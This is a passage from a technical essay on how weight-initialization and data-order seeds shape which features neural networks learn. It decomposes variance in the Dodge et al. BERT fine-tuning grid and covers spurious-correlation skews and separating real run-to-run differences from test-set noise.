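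To put a number on this, let s² be the variance of the scores within a training set of n images. The scores at any two positions in a random order have a covariance of −s²/(n − 1), a fact that Sweeney also uses to calculate variance across orders. The sum of the first m scores therefore has variance ms² − m(m − 1)s²/(n − 1). Dividing by m² gives the variance of the prefix's lead around the lead in the whole training set:

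Var(lead in the prefix) = (s²/m) · (n − m)/(n − 1)

In a training set of 10,000 images where the circle leads by exactly one percentage point, the correction factor (n − m)/(n − 1) is still 0.97 after 256 images, and the square is ahead in about 35% of orders. After 5,000 images the factor is 0.5, and the square is ahead in under 1% of orders, compared with about 4% for 5,000 freshly drawn images. At the end of the epoch the factor is zero, and the circle leads by one percentage point in every order.

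A prefix's lead can therefore differ from the true gap because of which examples were drawn for the training set and because of their order. Averaged over possible training sets, the variance of the lead around the true gap is (d − Δ²)/m. The draw of the data contributes a share m/n of this variance, and the order contributes the rest. For a prefix of 256 images, the draw contributes 26% if the training set has 1,000 images and 3% if it has 10,000. The order seed thus causes nearly all of the variance early in an epoch on a large dataset, and its share falls to zero by the end of the epoch, when the prefix includes the whole training set.

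Order therefore matters most in short races. The races in the earlier example lasted 320 images with large steps and 3,200 with small ones. In a large dataset, the square would be ahead after the first 320 images in about 33% of orderings, but after the first 3,200 in only 9%. The remaining images restore the balance in the count, but by then they may have little effect on the weights, because the leading feature already fits most of them.

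The smaller effect of reordering the same batches, described earlier, is still present after a full epoch. Shuffling also has an effect that doesn't depend on the particular order. *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* (2023) compares shuffling with drawing each batch from the full dataset, where an image can reappear in the very next batch. Shuffling behaves as if it added a step that penalizes variation among the examples' gradients. This might change which features networks learn on average, but the effect is the same for every order seed, so it is a poor explanation for differences between runs.

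Single-pass training uses each example at most once. If the supply of data is much larger than the run uses, the correction factor stays close to 1, and the run never completes an epoch, which would cancel the error. A new order seed then changes both the sample and its order. The table of reversal odds therefore applies directly, with n equal to the number of examples in the run.

For a run over billions of examples, those odds are negligible if both features appear in most of the examples, but they can be higher for features that matter for only a few inputs. If a corpus contains just 1,000 passages in which either of two cues bears on the next word, then n is 1,000 when comparing those cues, however long the run is.

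### Statistical and geometric skews

A training set can also lead a network to rely on a weaker feature even when the stronger feature still looks stronger in the sample. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) asked why classifiers rely on backgrounds when the shape of the object already determines the label. If most cows in a dataset stand on grass and most camels on sand, a classifier may fail on a cow in the desert. In the tasks they studied, a linear classifier can use a feature that predicts the label correctly on every example. A second, spurious feature agrees with the label on only a share p of the training examples. They proved that linear classifiers can still rely on the spurious feature because of two kinds of imbalance in the data.

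*Statistical skew* comes from the background being right in more examples than it is wrong. At the start of training, all examples affect the gradient about equally, so the push towards using the background is proportional to the share of examples where it is right, p, minus the share where it is wrong, which gives 2p − 1. If p is 0.9, this push is 0.8. Later steps should undo it, but the gradients shrink as the network fits the data. For classifiers that would eventually ignore the background, Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the background's contribution relative to the useful feature's fades only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time. Between t = 1,000 and t = 1,000,000, ln t doubles, so the relative contribution falls by about half. It fades more slowly when p is larger.

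The same expression shows how much skew chance alone can create. A background that is irrelevant in the population has p = 0.5 and should receive no push, but in a sample of n images its push has a standard deviation of 1/√n, or about 0.03 for 1,000 images. That is small compared with the push of 1 for a perfect feature. However, the pushes for the circle and the square are 0.82 and 0.80, and the difference of 0.02 is smaller than its standard error of 0.026.

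*Geometric skew* comes from how hard the examples are to fit. On data that a straight boundary can separate, gradient descent slowly approaches the max-margin classifier, which classifies every training example with a margin of at least 1 using the smallest possible weights. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that the weights needed to fit the training images grow with the number of images. Fitting only the minority, such as the cows on sand, therefore needs much smaller weights on shape than fitting every image. The solution with the smallest weights uses the background to classify the majority and adds just enough weight on shape to fit the minority.

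If r is the size of the shape weights that fit the minority divided by the size of those that fit all the data, the weight w on the background satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

With r = 0.04, w is at least 0.6. Moving a cow from grass to sand then lowers its margin by at least 1.2, so the classifier mislabels an image that it had labeled correctly with a margin of 1. With r = 0.9, w is at most 0.11, and the classifier still labels the same image correctly after the change.

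Nagarajan and colleagues suspect that the weights grow because larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult images. If so, the result also depends on which difficult images happen to be in the sample. Two training sets with identical counts for the circle and the square could still lead a network to rely more on different shapes.

To test whether statistical skew also affects neural networks, they had to remove geometric skew. They made two copies of each image, one where the spurious feature agreed with the label and one where it disagreed, and then duplicated the agreeing copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplication changes the counts but adds no new points to fit. Networks trained on the skewed dataset were less robust to changes in the spurious feature than networks trained on the balanced one, both on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 photographs with a coloured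 line added.

More data does not necessarily prevent this. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), which uses a similar toy model, notes that statistical skew can remain even when the sample is large enough for geometric skew to disappear. A larger sample removes the accidental part of a correlation but leaves any part that exists in the population. The learning rate may also matter. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) studies tasks of the same kind and finds that large learning rates make networks more robust to spurious features. In the race model, large learning rates made the outcome noisier, so the learning rate may affect both how much runs vary and which feature they favour on average.

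Balancing the data does not always fix the problem, which suggests that the two skews are not the whole explanation. In *Evaluating the Impact of Geometric and Statistical Skews on Out-of-Distribution Generalization Performance*, Lynch, Kaddour and Silva (2022) built a dataset without any spurious correlation they could conceive of between interpretable factors. Their classifiers still did worse on out-of-distribution data than on ordinary test data. The benchmark *Spawrious* (2023) likewise contains spurious correlations that harm generalization even when the classes are perfectly balanced among groups.

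These results don't contradict the theorems, which cover linear classifiers on a restricted class of tasks, but they do suggest that balancing the features a person can name is not enough. Nagarajan and colleagues had themselves found an example when they tinted most photographs of cats and dogs blue and the rest green, with no correlation between tint and animal. When they tested the network on green images only, accuracy fell by roughly 20% or more. They traced the drop to a correlation between the label and a component of the difference between two colour channels, which nobody would notice by looking at the pictures.

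### Accidental features in small counts

When a class has few examples, an irrelevant feature can seem to identify it perfectly. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, calculate that an irrelevant feature with two equally likely values has the same value in all n examples of a rare class with probability 2^(1−n). For ten examples, that is about 1 in 500. But an image has many properties, and among 1,000 independent irrelevant ones, we would expect about two to have the same value in all ten examples. Examples of the common class can reveal the coincidence, because about half of them will also have that value.

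Hackstein and Bender used medical images, with the hospital an image came from as the misleading feature. One value of this feature appeared in 90% of the 100 images in the rare class and 10% of those in the common class. Accuracy, averaged over the four combinations of class and hospital feature, was lowest when the common class also had 100 images. It rose as they added more images of the common class, then fell when that class had 30 times as many images as the rare class. Because they built the correlation into the sample, the experiment measures how much a misleading sample lowers accuracy but doesn't measure how often such a sample arises by chance.

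In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) found that networks can learn a spurious pattern from very few examples. They added a fixed pattern to a handful of images from one class in datasets of 50,000 or 60,000 and trained five networks with different seeds for each setting. They measured how often adding the pattern to a test image raised the predicted probability of that class by more than ten percentage points. When the pattern was strong random noise, this rate was significantly higher with three altered training images than with none, on all three datasets and for both classes they targeted. Small, compact patterns generally had less effect than noise spread over the whole image.

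Accuracy on normal test images barely changed, so the networks apparently kept the features they already used and added the pattern to them. This shows that a network can learn an accident of the sample that ordinary tests miss, although one feature did not appear to suppress another. Yang and colleagues also describe a less artificial case from earlier research. A training set contained a picture of Tony Blair against a pink background, and the resulting classifier rated anyone against a pink background as more likely to be Tony Blair.

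A network may also learn a weaker feature even when chance plays no part. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed inputs made of many values of +1 or −1. Whether the first two values are equal always determines the label. The third value usually, but not always, agrees with the label. It is easier to learn because the network can use it directly instead of combining two values.

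They proved that the network learns the third value first and exponentially fast, and that this hinders it from learning the correct rule. When exceptions, the inputs where the third value disagrees with the label, are rare enough, accuracy approaches 0% on them and 100% on all other inputs. This happens even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the correct rule if the third value were uninformative. They also found preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the correct rule too, without forgetting the third value, when exceptions are common.

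This proof uses single-pass training with very large batches, so sampling noise is small and the result holds for almost every set of starting weights. A run that prefers the weaker feature is therefore not evidence that the sample made that feature look stronger. To draw that conclusion, an experimenter would first have to show that the two features are about equally easy to learn.

### Near ties without a direct test

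None of these experiments set two features a percentage point apart, drew many training sets from the same population, and checked whether each network followed the feature that led in its own set or prefix. The formula gives the odds that the count is reversed, but not how strongly a reversed count affects the network. The race model allows only a rough guess at that effect.

In samples of 1,000 where the square leads, its average lead is about 0.75 percentage points. By the 2p − 1 rule, the circle's advantage in growth rate then changes from +0.02 to −0.015. With the same head starts as in the earlier small-step example and no noise from data order, the circle's share of wins falls from about 66% to about 38%. So a network trained on a reversed sample would still often learn the better feature, because lucky starting weights can offset the unlucky sample.

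Real networks may not follow the count this closely. The count weights every image equally, but after the first few steps a network's gradients come mostly from the images it still gets wrong. A few difficult images where only the circle predicts the correct label could then outweigh a larger number of easy ones that favour the square.

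## Dividing the variation between the two seeds: the BERT fine-tuning grid

In the race model, either seed could matter more, depending on quantities that have to be measured in real networks. In 2020, Dodge and colleagues made an early and unusually large attempt, fine-tuning the language model BERT 2,100 times and changing only the two seeds. They recorded test scores, not which features the networks used, but the same arithmetic can divide either kind of variation between the two seeds.

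### Every initialization with every order

The experiments used BERT-large, the larger of BERT's two standard versions, on four tasks from GLUE, a collection of English-language tests. In MRPC the network judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, and in RTE whether one sentence follows from another. In CoLA it judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and in SST whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative opinion.

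For each of the three smaller tasks, Dodge and colleagues used 25 initialization seeds and 25 order seeds, and trained one network for each of the 625 combinations. For SST they used 15 of each, for 225 combinations. An experiment that covers every combination has a *crossed design*. Each run lasted three epochs, with batches of 16 and a learning rate of 0.00002. The initialization seed set only the starting weights of the new output layer, which make up 0.0006% of the network's weights.

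| | MRPC | RTE | CoLA | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training examples** | 3,700 | 2,500 | 8,600 | 67,000 |
| **Standard deviation, both seeds vary** | 0.061 | 0.069 | 0.101 | 0.0028 |
| **Only initialization varies** | 0.059 | 0.067 | 0.095 | 0.0024 |
| **Only order varies** | 0.058 | 0.066 | 0.090 | 0.0028 |

The scores are accuracy for RTE and SST, a mix of accuracy and a related measure for MRPC, and a correlation for CoLA, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. To get the figures for initialization alone, Dodge and colleagues calculated the standard deviation across all the initializations for each data-order seed, then averaged the results. For data order alone, they calculated it across all the data-order seeds for each initialization and averaged those results.

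The best of the 625 runs on RTE reached 77.3%, while earlier papers had reported about 70% for the same model. On MRPC, the best run beat the published scores of three newer models. But on the three smaller tasks, some runs diverged, meaning that the network did about as well as if it always gave the most common answer. The scores on MRPC and RTE therefore fall into two clusters, and much of the standard deviation comes from the gap between them.

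The failures showed up early, by the middle of the first epoch on CoLA. With enough compute for 20 full runs on MRPC, the best plan Dodge and colleagues found was to start 41 runs and continue only the 11 most promising after 30% of the training.

They concluded that the two seeds contribute comparably to the variation, and the last two rows of the table are almost equal. Oddly, both are also almost equal to the row above them. If each seed independently caused half the variance on MRPC, fixing one would cut the standard deviation from 0.061 to 0.043, but it fell only to 0.058 or 0.059.

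### Main effects, interaction and noise

The explanation is that a seed can be good in one combination and bad in another. Write the score of the run with initialization seed i and order seed j as

y(i, j) = μ + a(i) + b(j) + r(i, j)

where μ is the average score over all combinations. The term a(i) is the amount by which initialization i does better or worse than average across all orders, and b(j) is the same for order j. These are the *main effects*. The term r(i, j) is whatever remains. It includes the *interaction*, the part that depends on the particular combination, and any noise that neither seed controls.

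An extreme case has no main effects at all:

| | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Initialization 1** | 90 | 70 |
| **Initialization 2** | 70 | 90 |

Each initialization and each order averages 80, so no seed is better than another overall, but changing either one always moves the score by 20 points. The standard deviation is 10 whether an experimenter varies only the initialization, only the order, or both. The race model had a milder form of this interaction, where a new order seed could change the winning feature with one set of starting weights and have no effect with another.

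Let A, B and R be the variances of a, b and r. Because the three terms are uncorrelated, the variances add up:

- With both seeds varied, the variance is A + B + R.
- With only initialization varied, b(j) is constant, and the variance is A + R on average.
- With only order varied, a(i) is constant, and the variance is B + R on average.

R, the variance due to interaction and noise, equals the variance with only initialization varied, plus the variance with only order varied, minus the variance with both varied. In the two-by-two example, R is 100 + 100 − 100 = 100, which is the entire variance. A is the variance with both varied minus the variance with only order varied, and B is the variance with both varied minus the variance with only initialization varied.

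For MRPC, R is 0.059² + 0.058² − 0.061² = 0.00312, or 84% of the total of 0.00372. The same calculation for each task gives:

| Share of variance | MRPC | RTE | CoLA | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Initialization** | 10% | 9% | 21% | 0% |
| **Order** | 6% | 6% | 12% | 27% |
| **Interaction and noise** | 84% | 86% | 68% | 73% |

Initialization has the larger main effect on the three small tasks, while data order has the larger main effect on SST. Dodge and colleagues noticed the same pattern when they compared the best and worst seeds. They suggested that SST has more data to order, and that its longer runs, about 12,600 updates compared with fewer than 500 on RTE, give the weights more time to move away from their starting values.

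### How far to trust the shares

These percentages are estimates from rounded figures, not values that Dodge and colleagues published. Subtracting nearly equal numbers magnifies the rounding error. On MRPC, the unrounded values could put initialization's share of the variation between 7% and 13% and data order's between 3% and 10%. On SST, initialization's share could be as high as 7%.

A less obvious problem is that the published figures are averages of standard deviations, while the identity uses averages of variances. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so the calculation overstates the main effects. The error is worst when failures are rare. Suppose that 3% of the CoLA runs failed at random with a score of 0 and the rest scored around 0.6, which would produce about the observed total variance. Nearly half of the seeds would then have no failures among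 their 25 runs and a tiny standard deviation, while the others would have a large one. The average would be about 0.08, and the calculation would attribute almost 40% of the variance to each kind of seed, even though no seed was better than any other.

The 21% and 12% for CoLA are therefore not evidence of real main effects. On MRPC and RTE, failures were more common and so more evenly spread, and the distortion is only a few percentage points. The main effects on these two tasks are probably somewhat smaller than the table shows, and the remainder larger.

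The makeup of the remainder is harder to establish because Dodge and colleagues ran each combination only once. They used dropout but name no separate seed for it. If neither seed fixed the dropout, the remainder includes its effect, along with any effect of rounding. Running each combination twice would separate this noise, which would appear as differences between repeats, from the interaction between the two seeds.

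Some interaction would arise even if the two seeds acted independently, because a run either fails or succeeds. Suppose each seed adds a positive or negative amount to a score, and the run fails when the total passes a threshold. If the two amounts are equally variable and one run in five fails, which is roughly what the spread on MRPC implies, each seed's main effect accounts for about 29% of the variance in outcomes and interaction for the other 41%. The remainder after the main effects on MRPC is 84%, about twice that. So either there was a lot of noise, or the seeds combined in a more complicated way than addition.

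### Varying one seed at a time

A full grid of 25 initializations and 25 data orders takes 625 training runs. A *one-at-a-time design* takes only 50, because the experimenter fixes the order and trains 25 initializations, then fixes the initialization and trains 25 orders. The results estimate A + R and B + R, but each estimate comes from a single value of the fixed seed and will be unrepresentative if that value is unusual.

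Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, showed how large this error can be. In one experiment, which involved no training, they gave the language model Flan-T5 a few labelled examples in its prompt and changed their order. With everything else fixed at a single setting, the order of the examples produced a standard deviation of 3.01 points, more than the 2.24 they found when everything varied. When they repeated the test at many settings of the other factors and averaged the results, the standard deviation from order fell to 0.87. For another model, Zephyr-7B, the split into training and test data looked less important at a single setting than it did on average across many.

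Results from varying one seed at a time also exaggerate how much fixing that seed would reduce the variation. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained image generators and separately varied the initialization, the data order and the random noise in the training objective. The three variances added up to about 29% more than the variance with everything random. They point out that each source produces more variance alone than it adds to the others. On MRPC, varying only the initialization reproduces 97% of the total standard deviation, but fixing it removes only 5%.

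The identity also applies to the small language models in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, where it attributes 23% of the variance in loss to initialization, 14% to data order and 63% to the remainder. These shares could easily be far off, though, because each figure is based on five models.

### Are some seeds better than others?

Dodge and colleagues also claimed that some seeds are consistently better than others. For each task they picked the initialization seed with the best average and the one with the worst, and tested whether the difference was statistically significant. They did the same for order seeds. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two seeds were in fact equally good, and all eight came out below the usual limit of 0.05:

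| | MRPC | RTE | CoLA | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Initialization** | 0.000002 | 0.00028 | 0.0070 | 0.033 |
| **Order** | 0.0083 | 0.0032 | 0.011 | 0.000013 |

The researchers chose which seeds to compare after looking at the results, which biases the comparison. Even if all 25 seeds were equally good, their averages would differ by chance, and the best and worst would differ most. According to Minitab's *Unbiasing constants d2(), d3(), and d4()*, the gap between the highest and lowest draws from a bell curve averages about 3.9 standard deviations for 25 draws and 3.5 for 15. Comparing the best and worst of 25 equally good seeds would therefore typically give a p-value of about 0.008, or about 0.02 with 15 seeds. Four of the eight published p-values are close to these figures or larger.

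A simple correction is to multiply each p-value by the number of pairs the experimenters could have picked, which is 300 for 25 seeds and 105 for 15. The corrected p-value is 0.0006 for initialization on MRPC and 0.0014 for order on SST, so both findings remain significant. For initialization on RTE it is 0.08, which is borderline because this correction is stricter than necessary. The other five comparisons provide no evidence that any seed is better than another. The test also assumes that scores under the two seeds are about equally spread out, which is doubtful on MRPC if one seed fails far more often than the other.

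The evidence is better for one particular initialization, seed 12, which came first on CoLA and RTE, second on MRPC and third on SST. All four tasks have two possible labels, so the same seed gives the same starting output layer on each. Only 15 initialization seeds ran on all four tasks. If rankings were pure luck, the chance that any of those seeds would finish in the top three on every task would be about 1 in 200. Dodge and colleagues also noticed this pattern after seeing the results, and they left open what might make an initialization good.

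Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned a similar model, RoBERTa-large, on 13 tasks and found no sign of a seed that worked well on all of them. But they tried only five seeds and did not separate initialization from data order, so they could have missed a good initialization of the output layer.

### What it means for a seed to dominate

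Researchers who write that one seed matters more, or "dominates", may mean that varying it alone produces a larger spread. By this standard the two seeds are almost equal on MRPC, at 0.059 and 0.058, and Dodge and colleagues call them comparable in this sense. But both figures include the whole remainder, so they would be close even if one seed had no main effect.

Pecher and colleagues' importance score can also be high for a factor with a small main effect. They take the spread a factor produces on its own, subtract the spread of the averages across settings of the other factors, and divide by the overall spread. They count any factor that scores above zero as important. On MRPC, initialization would score about 0.7 and data order about 0.6, although neither main effect accounts for much more than a tenth of the variance.

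A seed can also dominate by having the larger main effect. On a full grid, this always gives the same ranking as the spread when each seed is varied alone, because that spread is the seed's main effect plus a remainder that is the same for both. Without the remainder, the difference looks much bigger. Initialization accounts for 10% of the variation on MRPC and data order for 6%, while on SST data order accounts for 27% and initialization for roughly none. In a one-at-a-time design, the ranking can change too, because each seed's spread depends on the value chosen for the other.

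A researcher may also mean that the seed better predicts how a new run will turn out. This is a harder test, because the researcher has to estimate a seed's main effect from earlier runs. On MRPC, two runs with the same initialization seed and different data orders have a correlation of only about 0.10, so the score of one explains about 1% of the variance in the other. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, a run's score did not predict how its initialization would do with other data orders, or how its data order would do with other initializations.

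If the outcome is the rule a network learns, a large interaction means that the effect of an initialization seed on that rule depends on the data order. An experimenter could therefore call a seed a "circle seed" only for a particular data order.

### Why the runs diverged

Later in 2020, two papers traced most of the failures on the small tasks to a detail of the optimizer. Zhang, Wu and colleagues explain in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020) that the version of Adam released with BERT lacked a step called bias correction, and that Dodge and colleagues were among the many who used that version.

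Adam's running averages of each weight's gradient and of the squared gradient both start at zero, so both are too small at first. Adam divides by the square root of the second, which takes much longer to catch up, so the early updates are too large. Bias correction fixes this by multiplying the step size at step t by

√(1 − 0.999^t) / (1 − 0.9^t)

This factor is 0.32 at the first step and about 0.15 at the tenth, so without it the tenth update is more than six times too large. It approaches 1 only after thousands of steps. A three-epoch run on RTE ends after about 470 steps, when the updates are still about 60% too large. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on RTE without the correction, 48% of runs finished below 55% accuracy, which is close to guessing.

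Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT*, examined the failed runs. The gradients had nearly vanished in the lower layers, and the training loss stayed near 0.69, the value for guessing between two labels. These networks had failed to learn the task, rather than learning a different feature from the successful ones.

Many researchers had blamed the failures on small datasets. To test this, Mosbach and colleagues cut the training sets of three tasks to 1,000 examples each. Many more runs failed when trained for three epochs, but the failures almost disappeared when the models trained for as many steps as on the full dataset, so the number of steps mattered rather than the number of examples.

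They recommended bias correction, a small learning rate and 20 epochs instead of three. Across 25 seeds, this changed the standard deviation of the scores, in percentage points, as follows:

| | RTE | MRPC | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Usual settings** | 4.5 | 3.9 | 25.6 |
| **Recommended settings** | 2.7 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

This means the variance fell by 64% on RTE, 96% on MRPC and over 99% on CoLA. Average scores also rose, from 50.9% to 67.3% on RTE. The smaller BERT-base had not shown this instability, even with the usual settings.

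So the grids for the three small tasks mostly show which combinations of seeds made training collapse under a flawed optimizer, and there is no reason to expect each seed to account for the same share of the variation among runs that succeed. Neither paper varied the two seeds separately, so neither provides new estimates of those shares. In the original experiment, SST better represents successful training because its scores were close to a bell curve, and on that task data order had a larger main effect than weight initialization.

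Even after the fix, Mosbach and colleagues found that RTE runs with almost the same training loss differed noticeably in accuracy on new examples. These networks had all learned the training data, so they may have differed in accuracy because they used different features.

The standard deviation may understate such differences, because networks with equal scores can still make different predictions on many examples. *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning* (Du and Nguyen, 2023) compared the standard deviation with six other measures, based on the networks' predictions and internal activity, and found that the measures tend to diverge more when the models are more stable.

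## Telling real differences between runs from test-set noise

The BERT grids show how test scores vary with the two seeds, but part of that variation comes from the tests themselves. Suppose that on a test of 10,000 images, every run gets 9,000 right and 200 wrong, and has an independent 50% chance of getting each of the other 800 right. The networks are all equally good, with an expected accuracy of 94%. Yet their scores have a standard deviation of about 14 images, or 0.14 percentage points.

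This noise is easy to mistake for a seed effect. If an experimenter repeats a run with the same seeds and the same rounding, the network gets exactly the same images right, so its high score looks like a property of the seeds. The advantage would disappear on a new set of images.

### Whether lucky seeds stay lucky

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained a nine-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 0, 4, 16 or 64 epochs, with 60,000 runs at each length. Only the random numbers differed between runs of the same length.

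| Test accuracy, in percentage points | 0 epochs | 4 epochs | 16 epochs | 64 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard deviation** | 1.87 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| **Gap between best and worst run** | 13.2 | 6.6 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

After 64 epochs the average accuracy was 94.42%, but networks from some seeds exceeded 95%, with over 10% fewer errors than average. To check whether these networks were really better, Jordan split the test set into two halves of 5,000 images. After short training, networks that did well on one half also tended to do well on the other. After 64 epochs this correlation had almost vanished, and the best network on the first half was not above average on the second. If the scores followed a bell curve, the top quarter of networks on the first half were about 0.26 points above average there. On the second half their advantage was 0.02 points.

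The same pattern held for individual images. Errors are independent if getting one image wrong doesn't change a network's chance of getting another wrong. Of the 60,000 fully trained networks, 36.2% classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the errors were independent, 21.97% would get both right. The actual figure was 21.83%. Among the nearly 50 million pairs of test images, only five deviated from the rate expected under independence by more than two percentage points.

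Jordan also simulated the scores by tossing a coin for each image, biased by that image's error rate. For networks trained for 64 epochs, the simulated standard deviation was 0.145 points and the real one was 0.149. For networks trained for four epochs, the simulated standard deviation was 0.22 points, far below the real 0.56, so these networks did differ in quality.

### Estimating the true spread

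The *distribution-wise variance* is the variance between runs in true error, measured over the whole population that the test items come from. Jordan estimates it by taking the observed variance of the test scores and subtracting the coin-toss variance:

σ̂² = n/(n − 1) · [ Var(err_S) − (1/n²) · Σ Var(err_i) ]

Here n is the number of test items, err_S is a run's error rate on the test set, and err_i is 1 if the run gets item i wrong and 0 if it doesn't. The variances are across runs. If a fraction ε of the runs get item i wrong, the variance of err_i is ε(1 − ε).

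The subtraction leaves the average covariance between errors on two different items. A network that is better overall is less likely to fail on either item, so real differences in quality make this average positive. If the networks are all equally good, the average is zero.

For 64 epochs, the rounded figures give a true standard deviation of √(0.149² − 0.145²), or about 0.034 points. Jordan's estimate is 0.033, which makes the true variance 20 times smaller than the variance on the test set. For four epochs, the estimate is 0.52. The estimator is unbiased (right on average), but with few runs it can come out negative. It also requires a record of which items each run got wrong, so a reader cannot apply it to a paper that reports only total scores.

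Tasks with two labels have a shortcut. Suppose a share q of the runs labels an item positive, so that the variance of its error is q(1 − q). Jordan assumes that the runs are calibrated as a group, which means that a share q of such items really are positive. A run then gets them wrong with probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, exactly twice the variance. Averaged over n items, and provided the true spread is small, this gives

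Var(err_S) ≈ error/(2n)

With an error rate of 10% and 2,000 test items, the variance is 0.1/4,000 = 0.000025, and the standard deviation is 0.5 percentage points. The difference in error rate between two equally good networks has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. Jordan tested the formula on 511 ways of dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups, and its predictions matched the measured spread closely (R² = 0.996).

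The true spread becomes small once training has largely converged, which need not take many epochs. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) used training runs of at most 20 epochs, and the distribution-wise variance was still at least five times smaller than the test-set variance. When Jordan doubled the learning rate from its best value, the estimated true variance rose fivefold, although the standard deviation on the test set rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points.

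### Real differences on unfamiliar inputs

Jordan applied the estimator to 1,000 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and to 1,000 fine-tuning runs of each of the two BERT sizes on MRPC.

| Test | True standard deviation between runs, in points |
|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10, 64 epochs** | 0.033 |
| **ImageNet** | 0.034 |
| **ImageNet-V2, new images meant to match ImageNet** | 0.071 |
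| **ObjectNet, unlike the training data** | 0.179 |
| **ImageNet-R, unlike the training data** | 0.181 |
| **ImageNet-Sketch, unlike the training data** | 0.257 |
| **MRPC, BERT-base** | 0.21 |
| **MRPC, BERT-large** | 2.08 |

On MRPC, the raw standard deviation was 0.80 points for BERT-base, mostly from test-set noise, and 2.24 points for BERT-large, mostly from real differences between runs. Picking the best of many runs, as Dodge and colleagues did with BERT-large, would help little with BERT-base, because the top 15% of runs on the validation set were only 0.09 points above average on the test set. Failed runs like those described earlier could explain the spread for BERT-large without any difference in features.

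The ImageNet result is more relevant to features. The same 1,000 networks were almost equally good on ordinary photographs, but the true variance in their accuracy was 57 times as large on sketches. This is consistent with the runs having learned different features. For example, one network might depend more on outlines and another on texture, and they would do equally well until the texture was missing. Networks that did well on ImageNet-Sketch also tended to do well on ImageNet-R, which contains many sketch-like images, but not on ObjectNet. The runs therefore seem to differ in something specific to sketches rather than in general robustness.

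Jordan calls the cause unknown in the main text, but in an appendix takes the result as support for a theory that behaviour on inputs outside the range of the training data depends more on the starting weights. This could happen if training never corrects a weight for a pattern absent from the photographs, so that the weight's random starting value affects the answer when the pattern appears in a sketch. Runs could then differ on sketches even if they had learned the same features from the photographs. The ImageNet experiment did not vary the two seeds separately, so it can't show whether initialization was responsible.

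A small spread on an ordinary test is no evidence that runs share the same features either, as the equally accurate circle and square networks showed. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) report a real case in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. Their 100 fine-tuned BERT models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the usual test, but between 0% and 66.2% on one type of unfamiliar sentence pair.

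Tests made from templates need extra care. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) divided the variance of BERT's scores across ten seeds in nearly the same way as Jordan. On MNLI, an ordinary test of whether one sentence follows from another, independent errors alone would give a standard deviation of 0.18 points, and the observed one was 0.24. On HANS, a test built to catch models that rely on superficial cues, independent errors would give 0.10, and the observed figure was 1.51. On a set of number problems, the corresponding figures were 0.33 and 3.76.

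Many items in such tests are near-copies, and a network tends to get all the copies right or all of them wrong. If a thousand items come from one template, a large spread between runs may reflect a single quirk of wording. But networks that follow different rules would produce the same pattern, because one rule decides many answers. To distinguish these causes, an experimenter can check whether the runs that succeed on one template also succeed on others that require the same rule.

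### How many runs and test items a comparison needs

Even without test-set noise, a standard deviation estimated from a few runs is imprecise. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard result for normally distributed scores. If s is the standard deviation of a sample of R scores and σ is the true value, then (R − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with R − 1 degrees of freedom. The relative error of s is therefore typically about 1/√(2(R − 1)).

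| Runs | Typical error of the standard deviation | 95% interval for the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35% | 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate |
| 10 | 24% | 0.7 to 1.8 times |
| 25 | 14% | 0.8 to 1.4 times |
| 100 | 7% | 0.9 to 1.2 times |

Comparing the variation from two seeds is harder because both estimates are uncertain. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% level, a study needs about 17 runs per seed if one standard deviation is twice the other, 49 if it is 1.5 times as large, and 865 if it is 1.1 times as large. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, the two standard deviations differed by about 5%. Confirming that difference would take about 2,800 runs of each kind, and the study had five. These figures assume that no runs fail, and they apply to only one value of the fixed seed.

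Test-set noise can make it very hard to tell which seed causes the real differences between runs. Suppose one seed caused all of the true spread of 0.033 points on CIFAR-10 and the other caused none, while independent errors added 0.145 points whichever seed was varied. The measured standard deviations would be 0.149 and 0.145 points, and detecting the difference would take over 10,000 runs for each type of seed. With a million test images, the independent errors would add only 0.0145 points, and about ten runs for each type would be enough. In one of Jordan's comparisons, 4,000 runs were not enough to distinguish a standard deviation of 0.158 points, with only the initialization varied, from 0.160 with everything varied.

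Out-of-distribution (OOD) tests need far fewer items when the rules give opposite answers. If errors are independent, the standard error from testing on n items is at most 50/√n percentage points, which is 5 points for 100 items and 1 point for 2,500. When runs differ by tens of points, a few hundred varied items are enough, and the number of runs becomes the limiting factor.

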